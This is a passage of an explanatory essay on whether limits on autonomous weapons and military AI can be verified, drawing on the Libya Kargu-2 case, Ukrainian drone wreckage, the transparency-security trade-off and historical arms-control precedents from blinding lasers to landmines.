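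Gubrud and Altmann believe that large-scale preparations would be hard to hide, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in its autonomous mode. This is plausible for a swarm designed to attack warships but doubtful for the hypothetical drone, because the army could do much of the testing with replayed video and records from ordinary patrols. To outsiders, this would look like the testing of any remote-controlled drone.

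The hashing is routine, but eleven years after the first proposal, Altmann listed most of the engineering as still to be done. Researchers would have to develop the glass boxes and try them in simulations, study possible ways of cheating, and then test the hardware with the help of governments.

### Limits that an inspector can see

Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting features of a weapon that people can observe or measure, such as its size, range or warhead, instead of its software. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could prohibit all small armed drones rather than only those with the AI to do this. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, even though the main worry was the nuclear warheads on some of them, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

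An inspector could weigh and measure the hypothetical drone's warhead and battery to check that they are within agreed limits. If the battery lasts 20 minutes and the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour, it can cover at most 20 kilometres, whatever software it runs. But the inspector would not learn who chooses the target. To break the battery limit, an army would have to buy, store and fit thousands of larger batteries, which takes longer than a software update and is easier to notice.

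These limits, however, apply equally to drones with a careful operator. Altmann writes that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best solution for verification, because inspectors would only need to look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But around 40 countries now own armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they will not give them up soon. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones of all kinds, according to Kallenborn. Countries are more likely to accept physical limits on weapons their armies do not yet depend on.

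Altmann also proposes more modest steps, including exchanges of photographs and dimensions, visits to bases, and observers at exercises, which European states already arrange for tanks and other heavy weapons. These would reveal roughly what kinds of drone an army has. An observer could ask to see what the hypothetical drone does when it loses its link, but the army would have switched the setting off beforehand, so the drone would fly home.

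States could also regulate behaviour that others can observe. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, because a foreign captain could see whether a ship followed them. They add that a software update could change the behaviour quickly, and that the approach would fail for AI in nuclear command systems, which outsiders cannot observe.

The wording of such a rule greatly affects how easily outsiders can check compliance. If the rule is "No autonomous drone shall strike inside a town", they have to find out whether the drone was acting autonomously. If it is instead "No drone of this type shall strike inside a town", a crater, a map and some fragments are enough to establish a violation. The second wording also forbids strikes that an operator has approved, and an army might accept that restriction for a few types of drone but not for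 all of them.

### What investigators could establish in Libya

The best-known test of what outsiders can find out after an attack comes from the Libyan civil war. In March 2020 forces of the internationally recognised government, supported by Turkey, broke out of Tripoli and pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar. UN investigators wrote in the report sent with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating forces. They named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. Newspapers covered the report as evidence of the first killing by an autonomous robot.

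The report does not establish that. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs in a casebook on the law of war, and they are quite loosely worded. They attribute the attacks on the retreating forces to remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons. They describe the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which is a description of what the weapons could do. A weapon that does not need a data link may still have one, just as the hypothetical drone usually has an operator even with its setting on.

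The paragraphs do not clearly report any deaths from an autonomous attack either. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, took a phrase about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the report, the phrase comes right after a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe losses of those systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) mentions only a "possible use" and also finds no definite statement that such weapons killed anyone.

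According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2, though it was unclear who had deployed it. The manufacturer, STM, advertised machine learning that could deal with vehicles and people. Kallenborn recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology.

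UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concludes that it is impossible to say whether the strike in Libya was the first autonomous attack. If the drones distinguished between many kinds of target and carried out the whole strike themselves, most definitions of autonomous weapons would cover them. If they only locked onto something and followed it with a camera, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. Observers on the ground could not have told the difference, and UNIDIR warns that even inspecting the inside of a weapon will not always reveal what it can do.

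The wreckage was strong evidence that somebody had broken the UN arms embargo on Libya, because a fragment of a Turkish drone on Libyan soil shows that the weapon was there. Debris is much weaker evidence for checking compliance with a rule on autonomy, which concerns what the weapon was doing in its last minute of flight.

Sealed records might have settled the matter, but investigators needed to know who operated the drones to request them, and that was unclear. The possible operators included a government fighting for its survival and a foreign supporter with little reason to document its role.

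### Wrecks and signals in Ukraine

Investigators have far more material in Ukraine, where both armies lose enormous numbers of drones, and Kallenborn wants them to use it. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude readings, pictures and video, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the parts of captured weapons to their makers. However, investigators have mostly examined drones to find out where they came from rather than who chose their targets.

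If somebody shot down the hypothetical drone and could read its memory, the configuration file would show whether the setting was on. The flight log might show when the link failed and which vehicle the drone was heading for. This would be better evidence than almost anything an inspector could get in peacetime. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy it on impact, and the other side usually recovers the wreck. A neutral body would need to receive the wreck quickly, with a record of everyone who had handled it.

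Kallenborn also suggests checking the radio, because a drone that seems unable to receive commands would, in his view, provide strong evidence of autonomous operation. This would show that no operator was steering the drone, but not that it chose its target, since it could have been flying to fixed coordinates that somebody entered before launch. That kind of autonomy is very old and worries few treaty supporters.

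A Russian attack drone called the V2U gives a rough idea of what investigators can learn from wreckage. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published a list of its parts, including a small Nvidia computing module, and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The module makes this claim believable, but it can't show whether a given V2U operated that way on a given day. The analysis also came from one of the warring parties.

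Outsiders might also notice that an attack was too fast or too large for human operators. Kallenborn proposes using sensors to detect reactions faster than a person's. Altmann mentions swarms that split into so many independent groups that an army would need an unrealistic number of operators to control them. Neither sign helps with one drone that strikes one lorry, and people can still control the drones in a large attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones launched from lorries, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators had taken part.

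That attack also resembled the hypothetical drone's jammed flight. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. People had apparently designated the targets in advance, so these drones might fall outside the Geneva definition under its exception for specific targets. But outsiders know that the drones switched to AI only because the side that launched them announced it. The published videos of burning bombers do not show whether an operator or AI was guiding the drone that hit each one.

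Investigators could sometimes learn more from the timing of a strike than from the drone's wreckage. An army that jams a road can record when it started jamming and on which frequencies. If a lorry turned onto that road five minutes later and the drone then hit it, an operator on a jammed link could not have picked that lorry. Investigators would still have to rule out a control cable, a second link and an instruction given before the jamming began. They would also depend on jamming records from the army whose lorry was hit.

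## Can states be inspected without giving away their secrets?

The army that sent the drone could settle many of these questions by opening its logs. They would show whether an operator approved the strike, but also how the drone navigates without a link, which frequencies it tries and where its operators are, all of which could help an enemy. An innocent army therefore has almost as much reason as a guilty one to keep inspectors out, and Turkey has already announced that it will not share source code. Political scientists call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets the transparency-security trade-off.

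### Why there may be no acceptable level of inspection

The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could simply let inspectors go everywhere. They model two states. One could arm in secret, while the other watches it and could respond by arming or attacking. The argument has five steps:

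1. Arming and war are expensive, so both states would gain from a deal in which one does not arm and the other makes concessions in return.
2. The deal holds only if the watching state would probably notice cheating in time. This sets a minimum level of openness.
3. Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the deal, such as weak defences. The more they see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race.
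4. Beyond some point, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum level of openness.
5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, and the states go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

The minimum comes from comparing what a cheat could lose with what it could gain. If one ignores the discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

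[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping the deal, G is the gain from ending up armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 150 and k is 1. The right side is then 14, which is 70% of S, so deterring a state from cheating takes at least a 70% chance that it would lose the reward. A cheating state already loses the reward in the 10% of cases where its effort succeeds and the new weapons become known, so the watching state has to catch at least two-thirds of the remaining efforts.

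Software fits this formula badly. If an army can switch on a setting overnight, λ might be 90%, so τ matters in only the other 10% of cases and better detection hardly helps. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short and that little arming happens within it. To meet that assumption for the hypothetical drone, inspectors would have to check the setting almost continuously.

An inspector may need to see more than a state can safely reveal. To check whether a particular setting on a drone is on, for example, an inspector has to see the drone's configuration file, preferably at a front-line depot and without notice. But the file also contains the map boundary for the next mission, and an enemy who read a few dozen such files would know where the army planned to attack. The army could install software that reports only the setting, but it would then have to prove that the software was reading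 the real file.

Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main result also holds when both states can arm. Their historical evidence is uneven, and is strongest for the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without any inspections because nobody could build one in secret. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected partly because inspectors would discover how little it had in its stores. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might stop believing that Britain could help it against Germany. A state can therefore want to hide weakness as much as strength, and an army whose recognition model often mistakes buses for troop carriers would want to hide those errors.

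Iraq is a more disputed case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were among the places inspectors most needed to see. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting coup plots. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to accept, because the United States invaded even though Iraq had let inspectors into the palaces in the final months before the war.

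During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could count by satellite. A 1951 CIA study had warned that more thorough inspections would make concealment harder for the Soviet Union but expose more American secrets. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, their work shows that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy has blocked important agreements, but not how often.

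### Drones, decision aids and data centres

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies on two variables. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Some technologies changed over time, so the comparison covers 29 episodes.

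| | Few other uses | Wide use in armies or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships and tanks. States often reached agreements, with no inspectors or with tight limits on them. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some narrow agreements, and accepted intrusive inspections for a few. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

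Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose an unacceptable amount about American space systems. All three attempts failed, but the same two governments signed treaties on missiles in 1979 and 1987, so bad relations alone can't explain the failures.

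Five episodes is a small sample, however, and Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies themselves. They also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles had changed. They had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets, as an American intelligence estimate from 1971 described. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make verification easier by keeping military and civilian equipment apart. Harack and colleagues similarly urge governments not to put AI data centres next to secret military hardware.

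The comparison of 24 technologies does not include AI because it excludes anything that is only a component of a weapon or an improvement to one. Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, but weapons, decision aids and data centres differ enough that they need to be placed separately.

The hypothetical drone carries a munition, so nobody who examined it would mistake it for a civilian one. But an agreement on uses depends on telling permitted weapons from forbidden ones, and Vaynman and Volpe's comparison doesn't measure how hard that is. For this drone, it is about as hard as it can be for any weapon. The drone's technology is also widely used, since the same chip, radio and recognition model may be used in a dozen other weapons.

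AI decision aids, which suggest targets or plans to commanders, are probably the hardest systems to inspect without exposing secrets. Rakotoarimanga (2026) observes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that military and civilian AI systems are becoming harder to separate. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to link information from every branch of the armed forces and analyse it with AI. The programme also covers nuclear command and control. An inspector who learned enough to judge whether AI was influencing nuclear decisions would also learn how the whole American military shares information.

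*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that data centres fall somewhere in between. The building is large and immobile, like a missile silo, but the work inside is more like biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A rule on the number of chips is therefore fairly easy to check, while a rule on how they are used falls in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the dead zone states should restrict behaviour instead of technology, although other states can then respond only after the damage is done. Restricting behaviour would help with attacks on satellites but not much with unapproved strikes, because outsiders can rarely tell them from approved ones.

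### Better monitoring and better spying

Better sensors do not necessarily make agreements easier. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains that satellites do, because they need nobody's permission and would be taking pictures anyway. But if the inspected state has to let a sensor in, it will want proof that the sensor collects only the agreed data, and giving that proof may require the verifier to reveal how its best equipment works. The state's suspicion is reasonable, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some spying, and both governments quietly accepted it.

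AI adds to the worry that inspections will reveal secrets, because it can draw conclusions from small amounts of data. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Even if the reports contained only totals, a series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's chips are. Combining the totals with satellite pictures and job advertisements could show much more. The verifier could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

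Sealed records of drone strikes would have the same weakness, because a hash hides the recording but the number of hashes from each unit shows how busy that unit has been. An analyst might notice that strikes in one sector had doubled and guess where the next offensive would come.

Daley argues that these problems feed one another:

1. The inspected state fears what others could infer from its data, so it provides less.
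2. With less data, the verifier has more doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's own country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. Meeting the stricter standard takes more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid.

A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely. Daley's argument is plausible, but it relies on reasoning and analogies because no such AI agreement exists to study. Conversely, asking for less access can make an agreement easier to reach. In the second round of INF Treaty talks, the United States asked for less access than before, and the Soviet Union then accepted inspectors.

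Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to check for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they should not see. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government. The approach also could not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

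Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strictest inspection systems have had no known major failure, although an earlier, weaker one repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, secrecy would be no bigger an obstacle to rules on AI training than it was to nuclear treaties. However, this record covers only inspection systems that states accepted, so it leaves out any agreement that secrecy prevented. Baker's conclusion is also about inspecting chips in data centres, which may not require access to any weapon.

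### Three inspections or seven

States that accept inspectors still have to decide how many visits are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and that the United States wanted seven.

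Suppose 50 tremors of uncertain cause occur in a year, one of them is a secret nuclear test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14% chance. If four of the tremors are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 23% and 46%. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites. A seismologist could improve these estimates, but could not say whether a 23% chance of exposure would deter the Soviet government, or whether four undetected tests would endanger the United States.

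Daley therefore calls both numbers political judgements, which is mostly right, though science had some influence. The Americans had asked for about 20 inspections a few years earlier and lowered the number partly because better seismology had reduced their estimate of how many tremors would be doubtful.

Opponents of a ban also had a real technical argument, which was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. They assumed this would be easy and cited it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. The two sides in the negotiations never agreed on the number of inspections, and they still differed over procedure and wording. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

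Negotiators on drones would face the same kind of choice. A random check of 60 drones out of 1,000 would very probably find at least one altered drone if an army had altered 50, but the chance would be only about 46% if it had altered ten. Governments would still have to decide whether ten altered drones matter, and a government that dislikes the agreement could always say that they do.

### Covering up what inspectors need not see

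Negotiators have also tried to make inspections less revealing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state must let the team in, but it can protect its secrets through a procedure called managed access. It may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to testing for certain listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

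Chemical weapons inspectors learn whether a site has forbidden chemicals and, ideally, little about what else it makes. The inspection rules apply to military bases as well as factories, but concern for commercial secrets strongly influenced them. Vaynman and Volpe report that industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, but even then no state requested one. A 1998 US law also weakened the procedure by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

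Managed access would work for limits on AI hardware that inspectors can check by counting or measuring. They could count the racks in a data centre with the screens off, or weigh a drone's battery with the rest of the drone covered. It would not work for rules on software, because logging off the computers would hide the software the inspectors need to examine.

### Measuring one thing and nothing else

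The INF Treaty is a better precedent for military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea after realising that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants, including those with stealth technology. The Soviet leadership came to suspect that its generals were protecting bureaucracy and incompetence more than military power. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans then proposed to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor at the exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

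Inspectors also used a neutron detector to distinguish two similar-looking Soviet missiles. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could identify the missile from its pattern while learning very little else about it.

The method still caused disputes. In March 1990, during a quarrel over how the Americans would operate their X-ray scanner, the Soviets sent missiles out of their Votkinsk factory without letting inspectors scan them. Instruments at declared sites also could not find the missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly passed to its allies. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty ended inspections after a fixed period to limit what each side could learn. Ending inspections was tolerable for missiles, because a state would need years to rebuild the factories and forces it had given up,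 but it would be much riskier for software that an army can change in a day.

Measuring neutrons worked because the Soviet Union could not easily make three warheads look like one. Software gives off no comparable physical signal. The nearest equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them the data behind it. Arms control researchers have studied a physical version that would confirm that two warheads match without revealing their design. Harack and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs close to ideal in principle, but judge that the proofs take far too much computing power to use on AI at scale.

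### A building that neither side controls alone

Coe and Vaynman note that a trusted third party could in theory remove the trade-off entirely by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state complies. In practice, each side may suspect the third party of bias or fear that the other side has infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

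Harack and colleagues would rely more on the neutral facility in their scheme for data centres, a building where software reads the secret files and reports only whether they comply. The two sides would build and guard it together, preferably in a country allied with neither. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if somebody attacked the facility.

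If the software could not decide, human assessors might look at the files and send out a single answer, yes or no. The assessors would remember what they had seen, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would be unworkable in most situations.

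The arrangement could suit civilian models and some military ones, although armies would probably insist on a long delay. But nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues say that one would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that the host country could always seize it by force.

Microsoft and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei have set a modest civilian precedent by letting governments read their source code in controlled rooms. From 2018 the board overseeing Huawei's centre in Britain could give only limited assurance about the company's equipment, partly because the centre's staff could not confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks. Inspectors of the drone would have the same doubt because of the software update problem.

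### Inspecting the regulator instead

The least intrusive approach is to inspect the national authorities responsible for AI systems rather than the systems themselves. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this because it protects their most valuable secrets. They expect verifiers to like it less because the information is less reliable. They point to a 2023 proposal for civilian AI by Robert Trager and co-authors, in which an international body would certify that a country's laws and regulators meet a common standard. Other countries could refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, which would give governments a reason to cooperate.

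Aviation and banking already work in roughly this way. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, examine a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, and how it licenses airlines and fixes safety problems. They do not certify individual aircraft. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends experts from some countries to assess others. It publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks are more cautious with customers from those countries.

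Both systems show outsiders whether a regulator has adequate powers and staff, but a regulator can have these and still do its job badly. The American aviation regulator was among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. In finance, many governments passed the required laws and then barely enforced them. The task force began grading results separately from laws in 2013. By 2022, about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, but most still scored poorly on results.

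This approach suits civilian AI, where the regulator and the company are at least different organisations and governments mostly want the rules to work. The main aviation treaty exempts military aircraft. For weapons, the defence ministry would be both regulator and user, and might have good reasons to want a lenient review.

Foreign auditors could ask some useful questions without seeing any weapon. They could ask whether a ministry has lawyers who review new weapons, how many it employs, whether they have ever rejected a weapon, and whether engineers must repeat the tests after a software update. An enemy could do little with the answers. The auditors might learn that a commander needs written permission to turn on a particular setting on a drone, but not how often the ministry had given that permission.

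## Do agreements that cannot be verified still restrain states?

A defence ministry could satisfy foreign auditors and still let its commanders switch on the hypothetical drone's setting whenever they liked. Most restrictions on AI uses would allow similar evasion, so their value depends partly on whether states keep promises that others can hardly check. Governments have made many such promises about weapons and kept a fair number of them.

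### The record of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, and they allow for some violations. Grouping their verdicts gives roughly this picture:

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
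| Successful, at least in part | 28 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons, weapons in Antarctica |
| Worked for a time, then lapsed | 6 | Limits on navies between the world wars, the INF Treaty |
| Mixed | 1 | Incendiary weapons |
| Failed | 6 | The popes' bans on the crossbow, rules on submarines |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned arrows |

Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference. Armies broke treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without signing anything. Several of the successes also had no inspectors, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth connect success with these features instead:

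- The weapon seems unusually cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising.
- Armies can manage without it, which they think matters most.
- The rule draws a simple line.
- Only a few states have to agree.
- Armies can follow the rule in practice, and can see whether others do.

In the Second World War, a simple limit lasted longer than a complicated one. Britain and Germany both kept poison gas off the battlefield, and both at first tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" worked because it was unambiguous, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The limits on bombing raised similar questions because they allowed attacks on factories and railways inside cities. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany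 began the Blitz, and neither side returned to the earlier limits. A drone that mistook a school bus for a troop carrier could have the same effect, since the other side could not tell a software error from a decision to abandon restraint.

Restraint in the use of gas has also mainly protected those who could retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies in wartime fear retaliation more than condemnation. Germany murdered people with gas throughout the Second World War but never used it against powers that could reply in kind, and Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no means of doing so. Fear of retaliation would likewise do little to protect a village with no drones of its own from an army's autonomous drones.

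The survey is useful for finding why agreements succeed or fail, but not for estimating how likely a future AI agreement is to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth judged every outcome themselves, and it is easy to decide that a weapon had little military value once armies have given it up. Some of the successes required states to give up almost nothing. For example, no state was about to put weapons on the moon. Several treaties appear in more than one row, and the list leaves out agreements that governments never tried to negotiate because they expected to fail. The verdicts also date from 2022, and two of the agreements counted as successes, New START and the landmine ban, have since been badly weakened.

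### Blinding lasers

*Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported warnings from the Red Cross and other organisations that at least eight countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, were researching lasers that blind people. Human Rights Watch expected that, without a ban, these weapons would spread quickly to governments, guerrillas and terrorists. In October 1995, the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a ban. The United States joined in, reversing a 22-year-old policy, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995).

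The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is a very narrow ban. It forbids states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not from developing or keeping them, and it exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of a lawful use. States must train their forces to avoid blinding people with other lasers, but nobody inspects the training. Scharre and Lamberth found that no army had fielded the banned weapon as of 2022.

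The protocol on blinding laser weapons has held probably mainly because armies gave up little. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy. The protocol may also deserve less credit than it gets, because armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway. Large-scale cheating would have been hard to hide, since army doctors would have seen soldiers arriving with the same unusual eye injury.

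A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could copy the narrow wording and would draw on similar revulsion. But the lawful substitute, a drone whose operator approves each strike, stops working when the enemy jams its radio, and a doctor cannot tell from a wound whether a person or a machine chose the victim.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

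The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people in the programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. The programme continued into the 1990s, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

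Scharre and Lamberth still class this convention as generally successful, because most states have not pursued the weapons it bans. That seems fair of most states, but the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two that mattered most. Fear of exposure or of an American response might have restrained the Soviet government, but it had little fear of exposure and did not have to fear that the United States would restart its own programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969.

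Better verification might also have calmed Soviet fears. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

The United States could tolerate being deceived because it had nuclear weapons and did not need germ weapons to deter an attack. This suggests judging any unverified rule by how badly an honest state would suffer if its rival cheated. Cheating would also be possible with AI, because the work looks civilian and a state could hide a software setting far more easily than Biopreparat's laboratories. Unlike the United States, however, an honest army that met a large force of autonomous drones would probably need similar weapons to fight back, and might not have trained anyone to use them.

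### Submarines

Submarine attacks without warning on merchant ships were easy to detect, because a sunken ship has an owner, an insurer and often survivors.

Britain began arming its merchant ships in 1913. It said the guns were only for defence, but told captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany, which was under a British blockade, declared it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its captains in August to warn passenger ships and let the people aboard reach safety, and attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year.

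The rule restrained Germany for a while because the United States, a powerful neutral country, cared about it. By January 1917, the German leadership wanted to break the stalemate more than it wanted to keep the United States out of the war. It lifted the restrictions, and the United States declared war in April.

After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, arguing that the problem was how navies used them, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rule. Germany again followed it at the start of the Second World War but began to loosen it within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, although the United States had protested most about violations of the rule in 1915.

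Inspections could not have kept this rule in force, because obeying it could get a submarine crew killed. The enemy could also increase the danger, as Britain did by arming merchant ships, which made surfacing riskier. Similarly, if a rule requires an operator to approve each strike, the more an army jams radio links, the more missions the other side loses by obeying. The submarine rules therefore look like the closest precedent for the hypothetical drone in a major war.

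### Landmines

States have tried two kinds of rule on landmines. A 1980 protocol allowed armies to use mines near towns if they marked the minefields or met certain other conditions. Scharre and Lamberth call this approach "a miserable failure", and cite an estimate of more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 banned all anti-personnel mines. It has no regular inspections, but members must report on the destruction of their stocks. By 2022, states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

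The ban also influenced countries that never joined. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Still, the comparison makes the ban look somewhat more effective than it was, since many governments signed it just after the Cold War, when they did not expect to need mines.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The treaty does not allow Ukraine to leave during a war, but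 Ukraine says it has suspended its membership. The *Monitor* calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine is making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones.

The Trump administration also reversed the earlier American limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The two worst-affected countries, Myanmar and Syria, never joined the treaty.

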